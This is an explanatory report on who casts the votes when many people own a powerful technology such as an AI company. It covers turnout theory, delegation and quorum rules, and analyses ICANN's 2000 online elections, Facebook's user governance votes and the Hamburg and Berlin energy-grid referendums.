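# Proxy voting or direct participation: who decides when many people own a powerful technology

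## What it means to vote, to delegate and to stay away

In proxy voting, a person entitled to vote authorises someone else to cast the vote. Shareholders use it, and so do members of some parliaments. The alternative is direct participation, in which people vote themselves. This choice has lately become a practical matter for artificial intelligence. In July 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was floating the idea that the leading AI companies each give 5% of their equity to a US sovereign fund, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*. US officials were already considering a stake in June, as Euronews' *Public ownership of AI?* (2026) reported, and Senator Bernie Sanders has a bill of his own. If the public came to own part of these companies, its shares might well carry votes, and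 someone would have to cast them.

### Income and control

An ordinary share gives its owner a vote on the board and certain resolutions, and a claim on income through dividends or a rise in the share price. Companies can separate these two rights, for instance by issuing non-voting shares.

Most discussion of public ownership of AI is about income. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) describes a range of designs. In the most modest, governments hold small non-voting stakes, or warrants (rights to buy shares later at a set price), in companies that benefit from public computing power or contracts, and the returns go into a sovereign AI fund. A more ambitious fund would pay for public computing, school access or retraining. In the most ambitious design, every citizen receives a payment, as Alaskans do from their state's Permanent Fund. None of these designs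 requires citizens to vote. Kalash prefers this, and would put any public stake in a ring-fenced fund with limited voting rights, because a government that is at once shareholder, customer and regulator has conflicting duties.

In 2026 Canada's government agreed to invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, an AI developer in Toronto, and negotiated the deal through a state-owned company that manages government assets. In an interview for BetaKit's *Cohere deal won't be last time feds take stake in Canadian tech companies*, the minister for AI, Evan Solomon, said that the investment "gives us a seat at the table to control and build this technology". He was claiming control as well as income. A week later the federal budget set out a sovereign wealth fund, the Canada Strong Fund, with C$25 billion of public money and whatever it raises by selling notes to the public. The notes guarantee the buyer's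 principal and pay more if the fund does well, according to Bloomberg's *Canada's Sovereign Wealth Fund to Start Its Retail Offering in 2027*. Canadians who buy them have a claim on income, but the fund would own the shares and any votes attached to them. At the time of the budget, the fund had no executives or board members.

### Who casts the vote

Here, "owner" means anyone with a recognised share in a technology or in the body that controls it, such as a shareholder, an investor in a fund, a member of a cooperative, the holder of a voting token or a citizen. Under direct participation, owners cast their own votes, either on the question itself or on who sits on the board.

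A proxy is a person or firm authorised to cast another's vote, with or without instructions. An instructed proxy votes as the owner has already decided. In an extreme case during the pandemic, one government whip in the British House of Commons, Stuart Andrew, at one stage in 2021 held proxies for more than half the votes in the House. He cast them as each absent member told him to, so he had far less power than the number of votes suggests.

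A free delegate holds votes lent by others and decides how to use them. Committees of the US House of Representatives worked largely like this until 1995. Absent members left their proxies with the senior member of their party, and Republicans complained that a Democratic leader could use these proxies to outvote the Republicans who attended.

A trustee body is a board, trust or commission that decides on behalf of owners or the public, who may or may not elect its members but cannot tell it how to cast each vote. An unhappy owner can take a vote back from a delegate but not from a trustee body. For example, a British elector who has appointed a proxy can still vote in person if the proxy has not already voted, while citizens who dislike a sovereign fund's decision have no vote on it.

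Turnout is the share of eligible voters who vote, and proxies complicate the count. Officials in Taicang, China, reported turnout of 99.4% for an election in 1997. A study that removed the proxy votes found that only 48% of the voters in its sample had gone to a central polling station. Companies usually count shares instead of people, so a handful of funds can bring share turnout to 80% even when almost no individual shareholders vote.

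Many bodies use a quorum to prevent a small number of voters from deciding for everyone. A participation quorum is a minimum turnout without which a vote has no effect. An approval quorum is a minimum share of all entitled voters who must vote yes. Suppose a body has 1,000,000 owners, and 120,000 vote for a proposal and 60,000 against. With no quorum, the proposal passes. A participation quorum of 20% stops it, because turnout was 18%. If another 20,000 owners had voted against the proposal, it would have passed, because turnout would have reached 20% with the yes side still ahead. Opponents under such a rule therefore sometimes stay at home on purpose. An approval quorum of 25% also stops the proposal, because only 12% of owners voted for it, and extra votes against would not change that. However, an approval quorum also blocks a proposal that most owners would welcome but few vote for.

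### Why owners stay away

The economist Anthony Downs gave the standard explanation in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). Voting takes time, and informing oneself takes a good deal more. The return is the value of a better outcome multiplied by the chance that one's own vote brings it about. William Riker and Peter Ordeshook later wrote this as a formula:

R = pB − C + D

Here R is the net reward from voting, p is the probability that the vote decides the result, B is the benefit if the preferred side wins, C is the cost of voting, and D is any satisfaction the voter gets from the act of voting, such as the sense of having done a duty.

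The expected benefit of voting depends on p, the chance that one vote decides the outcome. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, derive p from a probability curve for the final vote share. It is about the height of the curve at 50%, divided by the number of voters. If the forecast is an even contest and the result typically differs from 50% by five percentage points, the height is about 8. Among a million voters, p is then about 8 in a million, or one in 125,000. An owner for whom the right decision is worth $1,000 thus gains, on average, less than one cent by voting. Downs also concluded that even people who do vote have little reason to study the question first, which political scientists call rational ignorance.

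Mancur Olson, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), explained why a large group with a common interest often fails to act on it. A good decision benefits every owner, including those who did nothing to obtain it, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. This problem is smaller in a small group whose members each have a lot at stake. If a resolution costs a million owners $10 each and brings a thousand insiders $5,000 each, the owners together lose $10 million and the insiders gain $5 million. Hardly any owner would give up an evening to save $10, but any of the insiders might pay for a campaign.

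Without D, the formula predicts that almost nobody votes in a national election, yet tens of millions do. Adding D lets it fit any turnout, which is a common complaint against it. Evidence from places that made voting easier or cheaper suggests that C explains part of why people stay away. When some Swiss cantons began to prepay the postage on ballot envelopes, saving each voter 85 centimes, turnout rose by about 1.8 percentage points. Internet voting in local elections in Ontario raised it by about 3.5 points. Both effects are real, but neither comes close to accounting for everyone who stays away. Duty probably accounts for much of the rest, and it seems likely that people feel less of it towards a company or an electricity cooperative than towards their country. If so, pB − C alone should describe owners better than it describes citizens.

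### Why delegates need watching

Delegation reduces the work owners must do to cast an informed vote. One delegate can read the documents for ten thousand owners, and a delegate with ten thousand votes is far more likely to decide the result than an owner with one, so the reading is worth the effort.

Delegates have interests of their own. Economists call this the agency problem. It arises when a principal hands a decision to an agent whose aims differ from the principal's and whose conduct is expensive to observe. Michael Jensen and William Meckling, in *Theory of the Firm* (1976), divided the resulting cost into what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on giving assurances, and the loss that remains after both. For example, a firm that manages funds may hesitate to vote against the directors of a company whose pension plan it hopes to run. Votes are also easier to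 buy when a few delegates hold them than when they are spread across a state. At the Republican state convention in New Hampshire in 1906, delegates traded and sold their votes for favours from a party machine allied with the Boston and Maine Railroad.

Olson's argument also applies to delegation, because an owner who spends a day checking on a delegate gives up the whole day but shares the benefit with every other owner. Delegation therefore moves the free-rider problem from voting to supervision. It may still shrink the problem, since a delegate's record is easier to follow than a hundred separate questions, and one journalist or rival candidate can follow it for everyone. That depends on the delegate's votes being public and on owners being able to take back their own votes. Some bodies also cap the number of proxies. A Dutch voter may carry at most two, and a party in New Zealand's parliament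 may cast proxies for no more than a quarter of its members. These caps don't make proxies more faithful, but they limit the damage a faithless one can do.

Suppose a fund holds 5% of an AI company on behalf of the public. If the fund votes the whole holding one way, it puts 5% of the company's votes on one side. Now suppose the votes pass to individual citizens in equal parts, a tenth of them vote, and they split 60 to 40. They cast 0.5% of the company's votes, and the larger side leads by only 0.1% of the company's votes. Delegating to the fund gives the public fifty times the weight in this example, but it also lets whoever runs the fund decide how to use all of it.

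### How small a minority can win

An active minority is a group smaller than half of the owners that votes in near-full strength while most others are absent. How small it can be follows from a short calculation. Let a share m of all owners vote one way, every one of them. Let the remaining share, 1 − m, oppose them with turnout t. The opponents cast t(1 − m) votes, so the minority wins when

m > t(1 − m)

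Collecting the terms in m gives m(1 + t) > t, and therefore

m > t/(1 + t)

| Turnout among the rest (t) | Minority needed to win | Overall turnout at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% | 18.2% |
| 30% | 23.1% | 46.2% |
| 60% | 37.5% | 75.0% |
| 100% | 50.0% | 100% |

The right-hand column matters for applying the formula to a real vote, because t is the turnout among the minority's opponents, while the turnout an organisation publishes includes the minority itself. To win, the minority needs just over half of the published figure. If a body announces turnout of 10%, slightly more than 5% of its owners could have carried the vote.

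A minority must be larger to pass a proposal under a stricter majority rule. If a proposal needs two thirds of the votes cast, the minority must exceed 2t/(1 + 2t) of owners. At t = 10%, that is 16.7% instead of 9.1%. An approval quorum of 25% raises the threshold to 25% of owners, however few opponents vote.

The calculation also assumes the hardest case for the minority, in which everyone else who votes opposes it. A fund with 5% of a company's shares would win alone only if turnout among the other shares fell below 5.3%, which is unlikely at a large listed company. But other shareholders seldom all agree. If 80% of the other shares vote, the fund can pass any resolution that gets just under 47% of those votes.

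### Penrose's resolute bloc

Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and geneticist, took this reasoning to its extreme in a 1946 paper, *The Elementary Statistics of Majority Voting*, which asked how much a united group can achieve when nobody else is organised. An archive of his papers includes a manuscript table titled "Percentages of Decisions Controlled by Resolute Blocs", which Wellcome Collection's *Graph and Tabulated Data* (1946) dates to about the same year.

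*L S Penrose's limit theorem* (Lindner and Machover, 2003) states Penrose's exact assumptions. All voters outside the bloc vote independently, and each is as likely to vote yes as no. A simple majority decides, and nobody abstains.

Let there be n such voters and a bloc of b people who always vote together. Each independent vote moves the margin by +1 or −1. The total of n such votes has an average of zero and a standard deviation of √n. The bloc adds b to the margin on its own side, so it loses only when the others happen to lean against it by more than b. For large n, the probability that it wins is about

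Φ(b/√n)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls less than x standard deviations above its average. A bloc of √n people therefore wins with probability Φ(1), or about 84%. In 68% of votes the bloc itself settles the matter, and in the other 16% it wins because the rest were going its way already. A bloc of twice that size wins about 98% of the time.

With 1,000,000 owners at full turnout, √n is 1,000, so a bloc of a tenth of one per cent of the owners gets its way in five votes out of six. At 5% turnout, only 50,000 people vote and a bloc of about 224 succeeds as often. (Penrose had no abstainers, so this second figure leaves out the owners who stay away.) Under the formula t/(1 + t), a minority needs about 47,600 of the million owners if only 5% of its opponents vote. The results differ because the formula assumes that everyone else is united in opposition,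 while Penrose assumes that their votes almost cancel out.

People read the same news and follow the same parties, so their opinions move together and their votes do not cancel out as neatly as coin tosses would. If a million people voted by coin toss, the result would fall between 49.95% and 50.05% about two times in three. Gelman and colleagues checked the coin-toss model against data from US and European elections and rejected it. Close results in large electorates are much rarer than the model implies. With n voters, the chance that one vote decides is roughly proportional to 1/n, rather than 1/√n as the model predicts.

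This makes the figure of 1,000 far too low. If the result again typically differs from 50% by five percentage points, the margin among a million voters varies by about 100,000 votes. A bloc of 1,000 then wins 50.4% of the time, which is hardly better than having no bloc. It would need about 100,000 members to win 84% of the time. The required bloc still shrinks in proportion to turnout, so with 50,000 voters it would need 5,000 members. However, the evidence that votes don't behave like coin tosses comes from political elections. Small shareholders who have never met and know little about a resolution may behave more like Penrose's voters, at least until a popular founder or a firm that sells voting advice leads them to vote the same way.

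### When absence distorts a result

Both calculations show what a minority can do if the absent would have voted differently from those who came. They are silent on whether that is so. Let s be the share of all owners who support a proposal, a the turnout among supporters and t the turnout among opponents. The proposal passes when sa > (1 − s)t, or

a/t > (1 − s)/s

If 40% of owners support a proposal and the rest oppose it, it passes only when supporters turn out at more than one and a half times the rate of opponents, whatever the overall turnout. The majority therefore wins when only 4% of each camp votes, but loses when 95% of supporters and 60% of opponents vote, even though overall turnout is then 74%, which most organisations would consider high.

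Low turnout leaves more room for such a gap. When 60% of opponents vote, supporters can vote at no more than 1.67 times that rate, because turnout cannot exceed 100%. When 10% of opponents vote, supporters can vote at up to ten times that rate. If absence had nothing to do with opinion, 50,000 voters out of a million would be a random sample, and their result would typically differ from that of a full vote by about 0.2 percentage points. In public elections, however, absence is often related to opinion. Voters and non-voters can differ a great deal when turnout is low, and the differences shrink as turnout approaches 90%.

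Some absent owners are also indifferent. If they do not mind which side wins, an active minority takes nothing from them, and one can argue that a vote decided by the people who care most has the right result. But from outside, indifference looks the same as ignorance or a lack of time. The million owners who lose $10 each in the example of the insiders do mind the loss, but the evening is worth more to each of them than $10. Telling these cases apart requires finding out what the absent owners wanted, either by asking a random sample of them or by comparing the result with a later vote on the same question that drew many more owners.

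## Online votes open to every user: ICANN in 2000 and Facebook from 2009 to 2012

ICANN and Facebook each invited the users of a global technology to vote on how it was run. These users could vote because the organisation let them, not because they held shares, and both organisations later withdrew the right. Very few users voted in either case. ICANN gave board seats to the winners regardless of turnout, while Facebook promised to follow a result only if 30% of its users took part.

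### Why internet users got seats at ICANN

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates the internet's domain names, such as example.org, and the numerical addresses behind them. The US government had controlled these functions through a private contractor, but in 1998 it began to hand them to ICANN, a new non-profit corporation in California. According to the *Report on the Global, On-Line, Direct Elections for Five Seats* by the Carter Center, which observes elections around the world, the government wanted private competition in domain names and a say for other countries in a network that had become global. It passed over the usual solution, an international body whose members are governments.

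That raised the question of whom ICANN answered to. *The Public Voice, Legitimacy, and ICANN* (2001), by a group of researchers and campaigners called the NGO and Academic ICANN Study, argued that the public had a stronger claim to choose ICANN's directors than those of an ordinary private company, because ICANN had taken over public functions and its decisions affected everyone online. Even a technical decision, such as adding a new domain ending alongside .com, involved trademarks and competition policy.

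ICANN's original design gave nine board seats to technical and commercial groups, nine to individual users, whom ICANN called its at-large members, and one to the president. In November 1999 the board favoured having users elect a council that would choose the at-large directors. Campaign groups attacked the plan at a meeting in Cairo in March 2000, and the board switched to direct election, though for only five of the nine seats. Appointed directors kept the other four for the time being.

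Each of five world regions elected one director, because the bylaws required geographical spread on the board and the technical and commercial groups had already filled their own seats without providing for it. Some people also hoped that five regional contests would be harder for an organised interest to capture than a single global one.

### From 158,000 registrations to 34,000 votes

Membership was free to anyone with an email address and a postal address. Applicants filled in an online form, received a personal identification number by post, and entered it on the website to activate their membership. Members voted online during the first ten days of October 2000, ranking the candidates in order of preference.

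ICANN had expected 20,000 registrations at most. A late surge, mainly from Asia, overwhelmed its server, and an unknown number of people gave up trying to register. The table combines the registrations ICANN (2000) announced when the period closed, the members counted in ICANN's *Final Total of Activated At Large Members* (2000), and the votes the Carter Center recorded.

| Region | Registered | Activated | Voted | Turnout of activated members |
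|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 787 | 315 | 130 | 41% |
| Asia and Pacific | 93,782 | 38,246 | 17,745 | 46% |
| Europe | 35,942 | 23,442 | 11,309 | 48% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 6,486 | 3,548 | 1,402 | 40% |
| North America | 21,596 | 10,632 | 3,449 | 32% |
| Total | 158,593 | 76,183 | 34,035 | 45% |

The first column is a preliminary count. The ICANN At-Large Study Committee, which ICANN's board set up in 2001 under former Swedish prime minister Carl Bildt, gave different totals in its *Final Report on ICANN At-Large Membership* (2001). It reported 176,849 registrations, of which ICANN removed 33,043 for real or suspected fraud, leaving 143,806. By either count, more than three quarters of those who registered did not vote.

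The largest loss of potential voters came before voting began. In Europe 65% of registrants activated their membership, but in Asia and the Pacific only 41% did. This was partly because of problems with the mail. By August 2001, 9,721 letters had been returned undelivered, 92% of them from Asian countries. The letters returned from Asia equal about one in six of the region's registrants who never activated, although others may have been lost without being returned. ICANN also addressed every letter in the Latin alphabet. The head of China's domain registry estimated that at most 10% of the Chinese users who tried to take part succeeded. But Asian members who did activate voted at nearly the European rate.

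### National recruitment and the winners

Media campaigns, some apparently sponsored by governments, contributed to the surge in Asia by encouraging people in Japan, China, Korea and Taiwan to register. The ICANN At-Large Study Committee quoted Toshimaru Ogura's account of the Japanese campaign. Ogura wrote that the ministry responsible for post and telecommunications directed the creation of a forum to get a Japanese director elected, and that an internal document at Hitachi assigned the company 1,500 registrations. According to him, managers asked each office and section for three registrations and required a report.

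In late June ICANN's technical staff noticed 1,500 registrations from a single internet address, apparently in Japan. ICANN accepted them because there could have been an innocent explanation and it had no way to check. The committee offered no evidence that the two figures referred to the same registrations.

Germany also registered far more voters than its neighbours, but the Carter Center attributed this to press coverage and local internet activists. The Center's observer learned of the campaigns in Asia and Europe second-hand, mostly after the fact, but he did see appeals to national pride himself in the official online forum where candidates answered questions.

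The winners were Masanobu Katoh of Japan for Asia and the Pacific, Andy Mueller-Maguhn of Germany for Europe, Karl Auerbach of the United States for North America, Ivan Moura Campos of Brazil for Latin America and the Caribbean, and Nii Quaynor of Ghana for Africa. Two were outsiders. Mueller-Maguhn belonged to the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, and Auerbach had accused ICANN's management of colluding with special interests, as InternetNews' *ICANN Names Names* reported.

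Very few votes decided these seats. ClickZ's *The Election Is Over* (2000) gives Auerbach 1,075 votes, Barbara Simons 771 and the law professor Lawrence Lessig 725. These are apparently first preferences, since 1,075 is only 31% of the region's total and Auerbach did not reach a majority until the fifth round. In Africa, 66 votes were enough for a majority, and one African vote carried as much weight as 136 from Asia and the Pacific.

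A block of 1,500 votes, the size of Hitachi's quota, would have exceeded Auerbach's first-preference total. In Asia and the Pacific, where Katoh won outright in the first round, it would have supplied only about a sixth of a majority, too little to decide the seat alone. Several such drives together might have decided it. Regional voting confined each national campaign to one seat, but it also created small electorates that a modest campaign could have swung.

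### Why ICANN stopped holding elections

The ICANN At-Large Study Committee agreed that users deserved a place on the board but rejected an electorate based on email addresses. It concluded that such an electorate was open to fraud and to capture by a determined minority or a single country. The election was also expensive, costing about $350,000, or $10.28 per vote, and up to $15.43 per vote including donated work and ICANN's overheads. About $150,000 of this went on the letters, roughly a dollar for each valid registration. If even 1% of the 400 million people then online had registered, the letters alone would have cost about $4 million.

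The committee also pointed out that only about a hundredth of one per cent of potential voters had voted. At that turnout, a tiny active minority can decide the result. But turnout is a harsh standard for a new election that few people had heard of, and the caucuses that chose the technical and commercial directors would presumably have done no better on it.

Better evidence of indifference came from the committee's consultation. The committee notified everyone on ICANN's list of registrants and held meetings around the world. On average, about 45 people came to each meeting. In the online forum, 100 people posted, and six wrote more than half of the messages. But the registrants had signed up to elect a director, and many may not have wanted to discuss ICANN's constitution.

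As a compromise, the committee proposed that individual holders of domain names, who numbered in the tens of millions, should pay a membership fee and elect six of the 19 directors. Registering a domain name would help prove that a voter existed. *ICANN, Legitimacy, and the Public Voice* (2001), by the NGO and Academic ICANN Study, proposed instead to keep membership open to anyone who signed up and to give members nine seats. The study's researchers had found that people in every region broadly accepted the election as legitimate despite its faults. They thought more time and money could fix many of these faults, such as the overloaded servers, but they too saw a risk of national capture where one country campaigned and its neighbours did not.

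In November 2001 the board accepted the committee's report and told ICANN's president, Stuart Lynn, to begin planning another election, according to ICANN's *At Large Study Committee Report* (2001). Early in 2002 Lynn instead published a reform plan that would end direct user involvement. CircleID's *The At Large an Insider's View*, an account by an angry supporter of the elections, describes how users organised against the plan before the board met in Ghana that March.

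They lost, and ICANN let a nominating committee choose eight directors and gave users an advisory committee. In this report's terms, ICANN replaced direct participation with a trustee body. It has not held another global election of this kind, though since 2010 organisations representing users have chosen one voting director.

The case against repeating the 2000 election was strong, because ICANN could not afford to verify who its voters were. The case against the committee's alternative, an electorate of domain holders who covered their own costs, was weaker. Some people had warned the committee that a board on which users held only a third of the seats could vote to abolish user elections. The committee thought the board was unlikely to divide so sharply, but recommended requiring a supermajority of the board for any such change, a rule the board had not adopted when it ended the elections.

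### Facebook's 30% rule

In February 2009 Facebook's users protested against new terms of service, largely out of concern over who controlled their personal information. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's founder and chief executive, said the reaction showed that users felt "a real sense of ownership over Facebook itself". The company offered them a vote on its governing documents and said the result would be binding if more than 30% of all active registered users voted (Facebook, 2009). Users would not vote on when or how the company launched products.

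This was a participation quorum, so votes on either side counted towards the 30%. Later changes to the documents went to a vote only if more than 7,000 users commented on them. eWeek's *Facebook to End User Voting on Privacy Policies* pointed out that as Facebook grew, 7,000 comments became easier to collect but a binding result became harder to reach. The number of votes required rose from 60 million to 300 million, which users had little hope of reaching.

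| Vote | Users | Votes needed for 30% | Votes cast | Turnout | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | 200 million | 60 million | over 600,000 | 0.3% | 74% for the new documents |
| June 2012 | 900 million | 270 million | 342,632 | 0.04% | 87% for the old documents |
| December 2012 | 1 billion | 300 million | 668,872 | 0.07% | 88% for the old documents |

Facebook adopted the new documents all three times. ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents* reported that in April 2009 Facebook waived its threshold because most voters had agreed with the company, and that its general counsel, Ted Ullyot, said it would consider a lower threshold for the future. It did not introduce one. In *The Facebook Site Governance Vote*, which opened the second vote, Elliot Schrage, Facebook's vice president for communications and public policy, confirmed that the process had not changed since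 2009 and announced a review of it. In June 2012 most voters opposed the company, and this time it relied on the threshold, treated the result as advisory and went ahead, according to the Benton Foundation's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote*.

That November the company proposed to end voting altogether. Schrage (2012), in *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents*, argued that the 7,000-comment trigger rewarded the number of comments over their quality. The complaint had some merit. Before the June vote, an Austrian student-led group called Europe v. Facebook had prompted users to post around 30,000 copies of the same demand, according to NBC News' *Facebook Privacy Policy Vote Won't Spark Change*. The duplicates were a reason to change the trigger, perhaps to a petition with verified signatures, but the company did not say why it had to abolish the vote as well.

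The proposal drew more than 20,000 comments, which triggered a vote on it. Of the 668,872 people who took part, 589,141 wanted to keep the old documents and 79,731 wanted the new ones. Schrage (2012), in *Our Site Governance Vote*, announced the next day that Facebook would adopt the changes. In place of votes, the company promised webcasts and a way to put questions to its chief privacy officer. Years later, as Meta, it resumed consulting users, through forums whose members it selected at random.

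### Indifference or an impossible threshold

ABC News' *Facebook Vote Ends, Along With Your Right to Vote on Facebook* (2012) took the December turnout to mean that many users didn't care about their right to vote. Critics had long blamed the design of the process. IT Pro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout* reported that some researchers in 2009 called the first vote "democracy theatre". During the second vote, the Oxford Internet Institute's *Your voice your vote* argued that Facebook had failed to inform its users properly and had set a quorum it knew they would miss.

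Poor notice explains less of the low turnout than the critics claimed. In 2009 Julius Harper, who had helped to organise the original protest, complained in *Facebook to adopt new rules despite vote shortfall* (2009) that not everyone had known about the vote. But in December 2012 the company emailed more than a billion users, according to Talking Points Memo's *Facebook Emailed More Than 1B Users About Governance Vote*, and advertised the vote in their news feeds. Turnout was still about a fifth of the 2009 rate. Some of those emails must have gone unread, but if lack of notice had been the main reason users didn't vote, a mailing on that scale should have produced far more than 668,872 votes.

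The wording of the ballot is a better complaint. *What Facebook users need to know about the big vote* (Guynn, 2012) reported that the emails invited people to vote on "global site governance", which does not suggest that the right to vote was itself at stake. Users then had to choose between two complete sets of documents. The new set ended voting, but it also changed the controls on messages and the sharing of data with companies that Facebook owned. A user who liked the new message filters and wanted to keep the vote could not vote for both. In WGBH's *Yet Another Shift in Facebook Policies Raises Privacy Concerns* (2012), one user said he did not have time to go through everything and try to understand it. A short question about voting rights alone would have taken him much less effort to answer. It might well have raised turnout several times over, but reaching 30% would have required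 449 times as many votes.

That gap is the strongest evidence for the critics. Engadget's *Facebook asks users to vote on future of voting system* (2012) noted that 300 million is more than twice the number of ballots cast in the 2012 US presidential election. Facebook's count of active users was also questionable, because people could be counted without visiting the site, according to DW. But even if nine in ten of those accounts had been inactive, the quorum would have been 30 million, 45 times the actual vote. Turnout would have missed even a 1% quorum, and no quorum that a company would plausibly have accepted could have made the result binding.

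However, the threshold may have kept turnout down, because users who expected the vote to miss its quorum had little reason to take part. The turnout therefore doesn't show how many users would have voted if their votes had counted. Facebook never held a binding vote with a low quorum, which would have tested this.

We also can't infer from the 88% what the other billion users wanted. If all users had been evenly divided, the vote would have come out the same if opponents of the plan were 7.4 times as likely to vote as its supporters. That is quite possible when opponents are angry and supporters are barely interested.

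The record partly supports both readings. Most users probably did care little about the governing documents, since so few voted even after the email to a billion people. But the rule also meant that the minority who cared could not win by voting, and protest had already worked better for them. According to EPIC's *88% of Facebook Users Oppose Changes to Privacy Policy and Voting Rights* (2012), Facebook withdrew its new terms in 2009 after 150,000 users formed a protest group. In December 2012, nearly four times that many people voted to keep the old documents, and the company overruled them.

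## Referendums on who owns a network: Hamburg, Berlin and Switzerland

In September 2013, voters in Hamburg decided that their city should own its energy networks. Six weeks later, Berliners backed a similar plan by about five to one, but it failed because too few people voted yes. Both cities have an approval quorum, which requires a minimum number of yes votes as well as a majority. Switzerland, which has voted twice on electronic identity, has no such quorum. In all these votes, the owners were citizens with a legal right to decide, which Facebook's users never had.

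### Two plans to buy back a grid

A city has one electricity grid, because a second set of cables under the same streets would be wasteful, so the grid's owner faces no competition. In Hamburg and Berlin the main owner was Vattenfall, a Swedish state-owned company. Its rights to use the streets were due to expire around the end of 2014, and campaigners wanted the cities to take over the grids.

The Hamburg campaign asked voters to instruct the city's government and parliament to bring the electricity, gas and district heating networks into full public ownership. The vote took place on 22 September, the day of Germany's federal election. Turnout was 68.7% and 50.9% voted yes, according to *Volksentscheide und Referenden in Hamburg seit 1998*, a list of referendums from the regional statistics office, Statistikamt Nord. The margin was about 15,000 votes.

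Hamburg's constitution makes such a vote binding on the city's government and parliament (Landeswahlamt Hamburg, *Rechtsgrundlagen Volksgesetzgebung*, 2015). The parliament can pass a resolution releasing both from the vote, but the resolution takes effect only after three months. During that time, 2.5% of the electorate can demand a referendum on the resolution.

In Berlin, the Berliner Energietisch alliance proposed a complete law. It would have created one public company to take over the grid and another to generate renewable power, with board members directly elected by residents. This would have given citizens a lasting role in running the business as well as a single vote on buying it. *Volksbegehren über die Rekommunalisierung der Berliner Energieversorgung*, the text of the alliance's petition, gives an official estimate of €2 billion to €3 billion for the price of the grid and the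 campaign's own figure of about €370 million.

Berlin voted on 3 November 2013. The official report, Landesabstimmungsleiterin Berlin's *Volksentscheid über die Rekommunalisierung der Berliner Energieversorgung am 3. November 2013* (2013), gives a turnout of 29.1%, or 722,109 of 2,483,756 eligible voters. The 599,588 yes votes made up 83.0% of those cast but only 24.1% of the electorate. The plan needed yes votes from 25% of the electorate, so it fell 21,351 votes short. At least 73% of voters said yes in every district.

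Hamburg bought its electricity grid from Vattenfall in 2014 and had bought the gas and heating networks by 2019. Berlin bought its electricity grid in 2021 for about €2.1 billion, which was within the range officials had estimated eight years earlier. It has since bought back its largest district heating network (PowerShift, *Discussion evening*, 2025). Berliners got public ownership of the grid even though the referendum failed, but they did not get the directly elected board.

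### Who chose the date

Berlin's government, the Senate, chose the date of the vote. The campaigners wanted 22 September 2013, when Berliners would already be voting in the federal election. Berliner Energietisch's *Presse-Einladung* (2013) cites press reports that the interior senator, Frank Henkel, had proposed 3 November. In July the campaign called a protest outside the city hall because of his proposal.

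Hamburg's government had less freedom to choose the date. The state's constitution puts referendums on the day of a state or federal election unless the campaign asks for another day, so a campaign can wait a long time for its vote. According to Landeswahlamt Hamburg's *Übersicht der Volksabstimmungen in Hamburg seit 1997* (2024), the campaign collected its signatures in June 2011, more than two years before the vote.

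Four days after the Berlin vote, the city's parliament debated the result (Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, *Plenarprotokoll*, 2013). Harald Wolf of the Left party said that an election-day vote would have brought out more opponents, but also many more supporters, and would have produced a real decision. He wanted the Senate to hold referendums on election days or lower the quorum. Frank Jahnke, a Social Democrat, asked why the campaign had been so late, when people in Hamburg had for a year been able to tell him the date of their vote. Wolf answered that the campaign had planned its petition around the September election and that Henkel knew this. The Senate had said the question first needed an intensive debate, but Wolf thought no such debate had taken place.

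The mayor, Klaus Wowereit, pointed out that 1.8 million Berliners had not voted in favour. He said some might have been lazy or uninterested, and others might have known that staying at home had the effect of a no vote. He objected to the opposition claiming these people as supporters. His objection was fair, but his coalition had no better grounds for claiming them. Michael Garmer, a Christian Democrat, called the result an impressive confirmation of the coalition's energy policy, although fewer than 5% of the electorate had voted against the plan.

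A rough calculation suggests that the date decided the outcome. If Berlin had matched Hamburg's turnout of 68.7%, about 984,000 more people would have voted, and the plan would have failed only if fewer than 26% of these additional voters had supported it. In Hamburg, 51% of all voters supported public ownership. The opponents would no doubt have campaigned harder in September, since they would have needed a majority, but they would have had to win over many more voters.

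A drawback of holding a referendum on election day is that people who came to elect a parliament are also given a ballot on the grid, and they may have no view on it. Walter Scheuerl, who spoke for the campaign against public ownership in Hamburg, wanted future referendum ballots to include a box for abstaining, according to a press release from Unser Hamburg – Gutes Netz (2013). This seems sensible, since it would cost almost nothing and would show how many voters had no opinion.

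### How a quorum changes who turns up

Under a participation quorum, opponents can do better by staying home than by voting. In a town of 1,000 voters with a 50% quorum, 300 people might plan to vote for buying the grid and 250 against. The purchase goes through if they all vote, but fails if 51 of the opponents stay home, because turnout drops to 499.

Once opponents understand this, their campaign will probably tell all of them to stay away. Supporters must then cast all 500 votes themselves, so the participation quorum works like an approval quorum of the same size. A boycott also weakens the secret ballot, since neighbours can guess how anyone at the polling station is voting.

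Boycotts can backfire, however. Suppose the quorum is 30%, with 320 supporters and 400 opponents. The opponents win if they vote, but if they stay home, the 320 supporters meet the quorum on their own and win. The opponents can only choose well if they can accurately forecast the other side's turnout.

An approval quorum removes this paradox but makes not voting count as a no. If the same town requires yes votes from 25% of its electorate, a proposal fails with 240 yes votes to 30 no votes but passes with 260 to 250. Opponents still have little reason to vote unless they expect the yes side to reach 250. They may prefer a quiet campaign, since a loud one brings out supporters. In a flyer supporting public ownership, the Piratenpartei Hamburg (2013) warned readers that every abstention would count like a no.

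Let T be turnout and y the share of voters who say yes. A proposal meets an approval quorum q when

yT ≥ q

Once turnout reaches twice the quorum, any proposal with a majority also meets the quorum. In Berlin this happens at 50% turnout, which federal elections comfortably exceed. At the actual turnout of 29.1%, the plan needed 86% of the vote. Whoever sets the date can therefore often decide whether the quorum matters.

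| Vote | With an election? | Turnout | Yes, share of votes | Yes, share of electorate | Approval quorum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin, water contracts, 2011 | No | 27.5% | 98.2% | 27.0% | 25% | Passed |
| Hamburg, energy networks, 2013 | Yes | 68.7% | 50.9% | about 34% | Tied to the election | Passed |
| Berlin, energy supply, 2013 | No | 29.1% | 83.0% | 24.1% | 25% | Failed |
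| Berlin, climate target, 2023 | No | about 36% | 50.9% | 18.2% | 25% | Failed |
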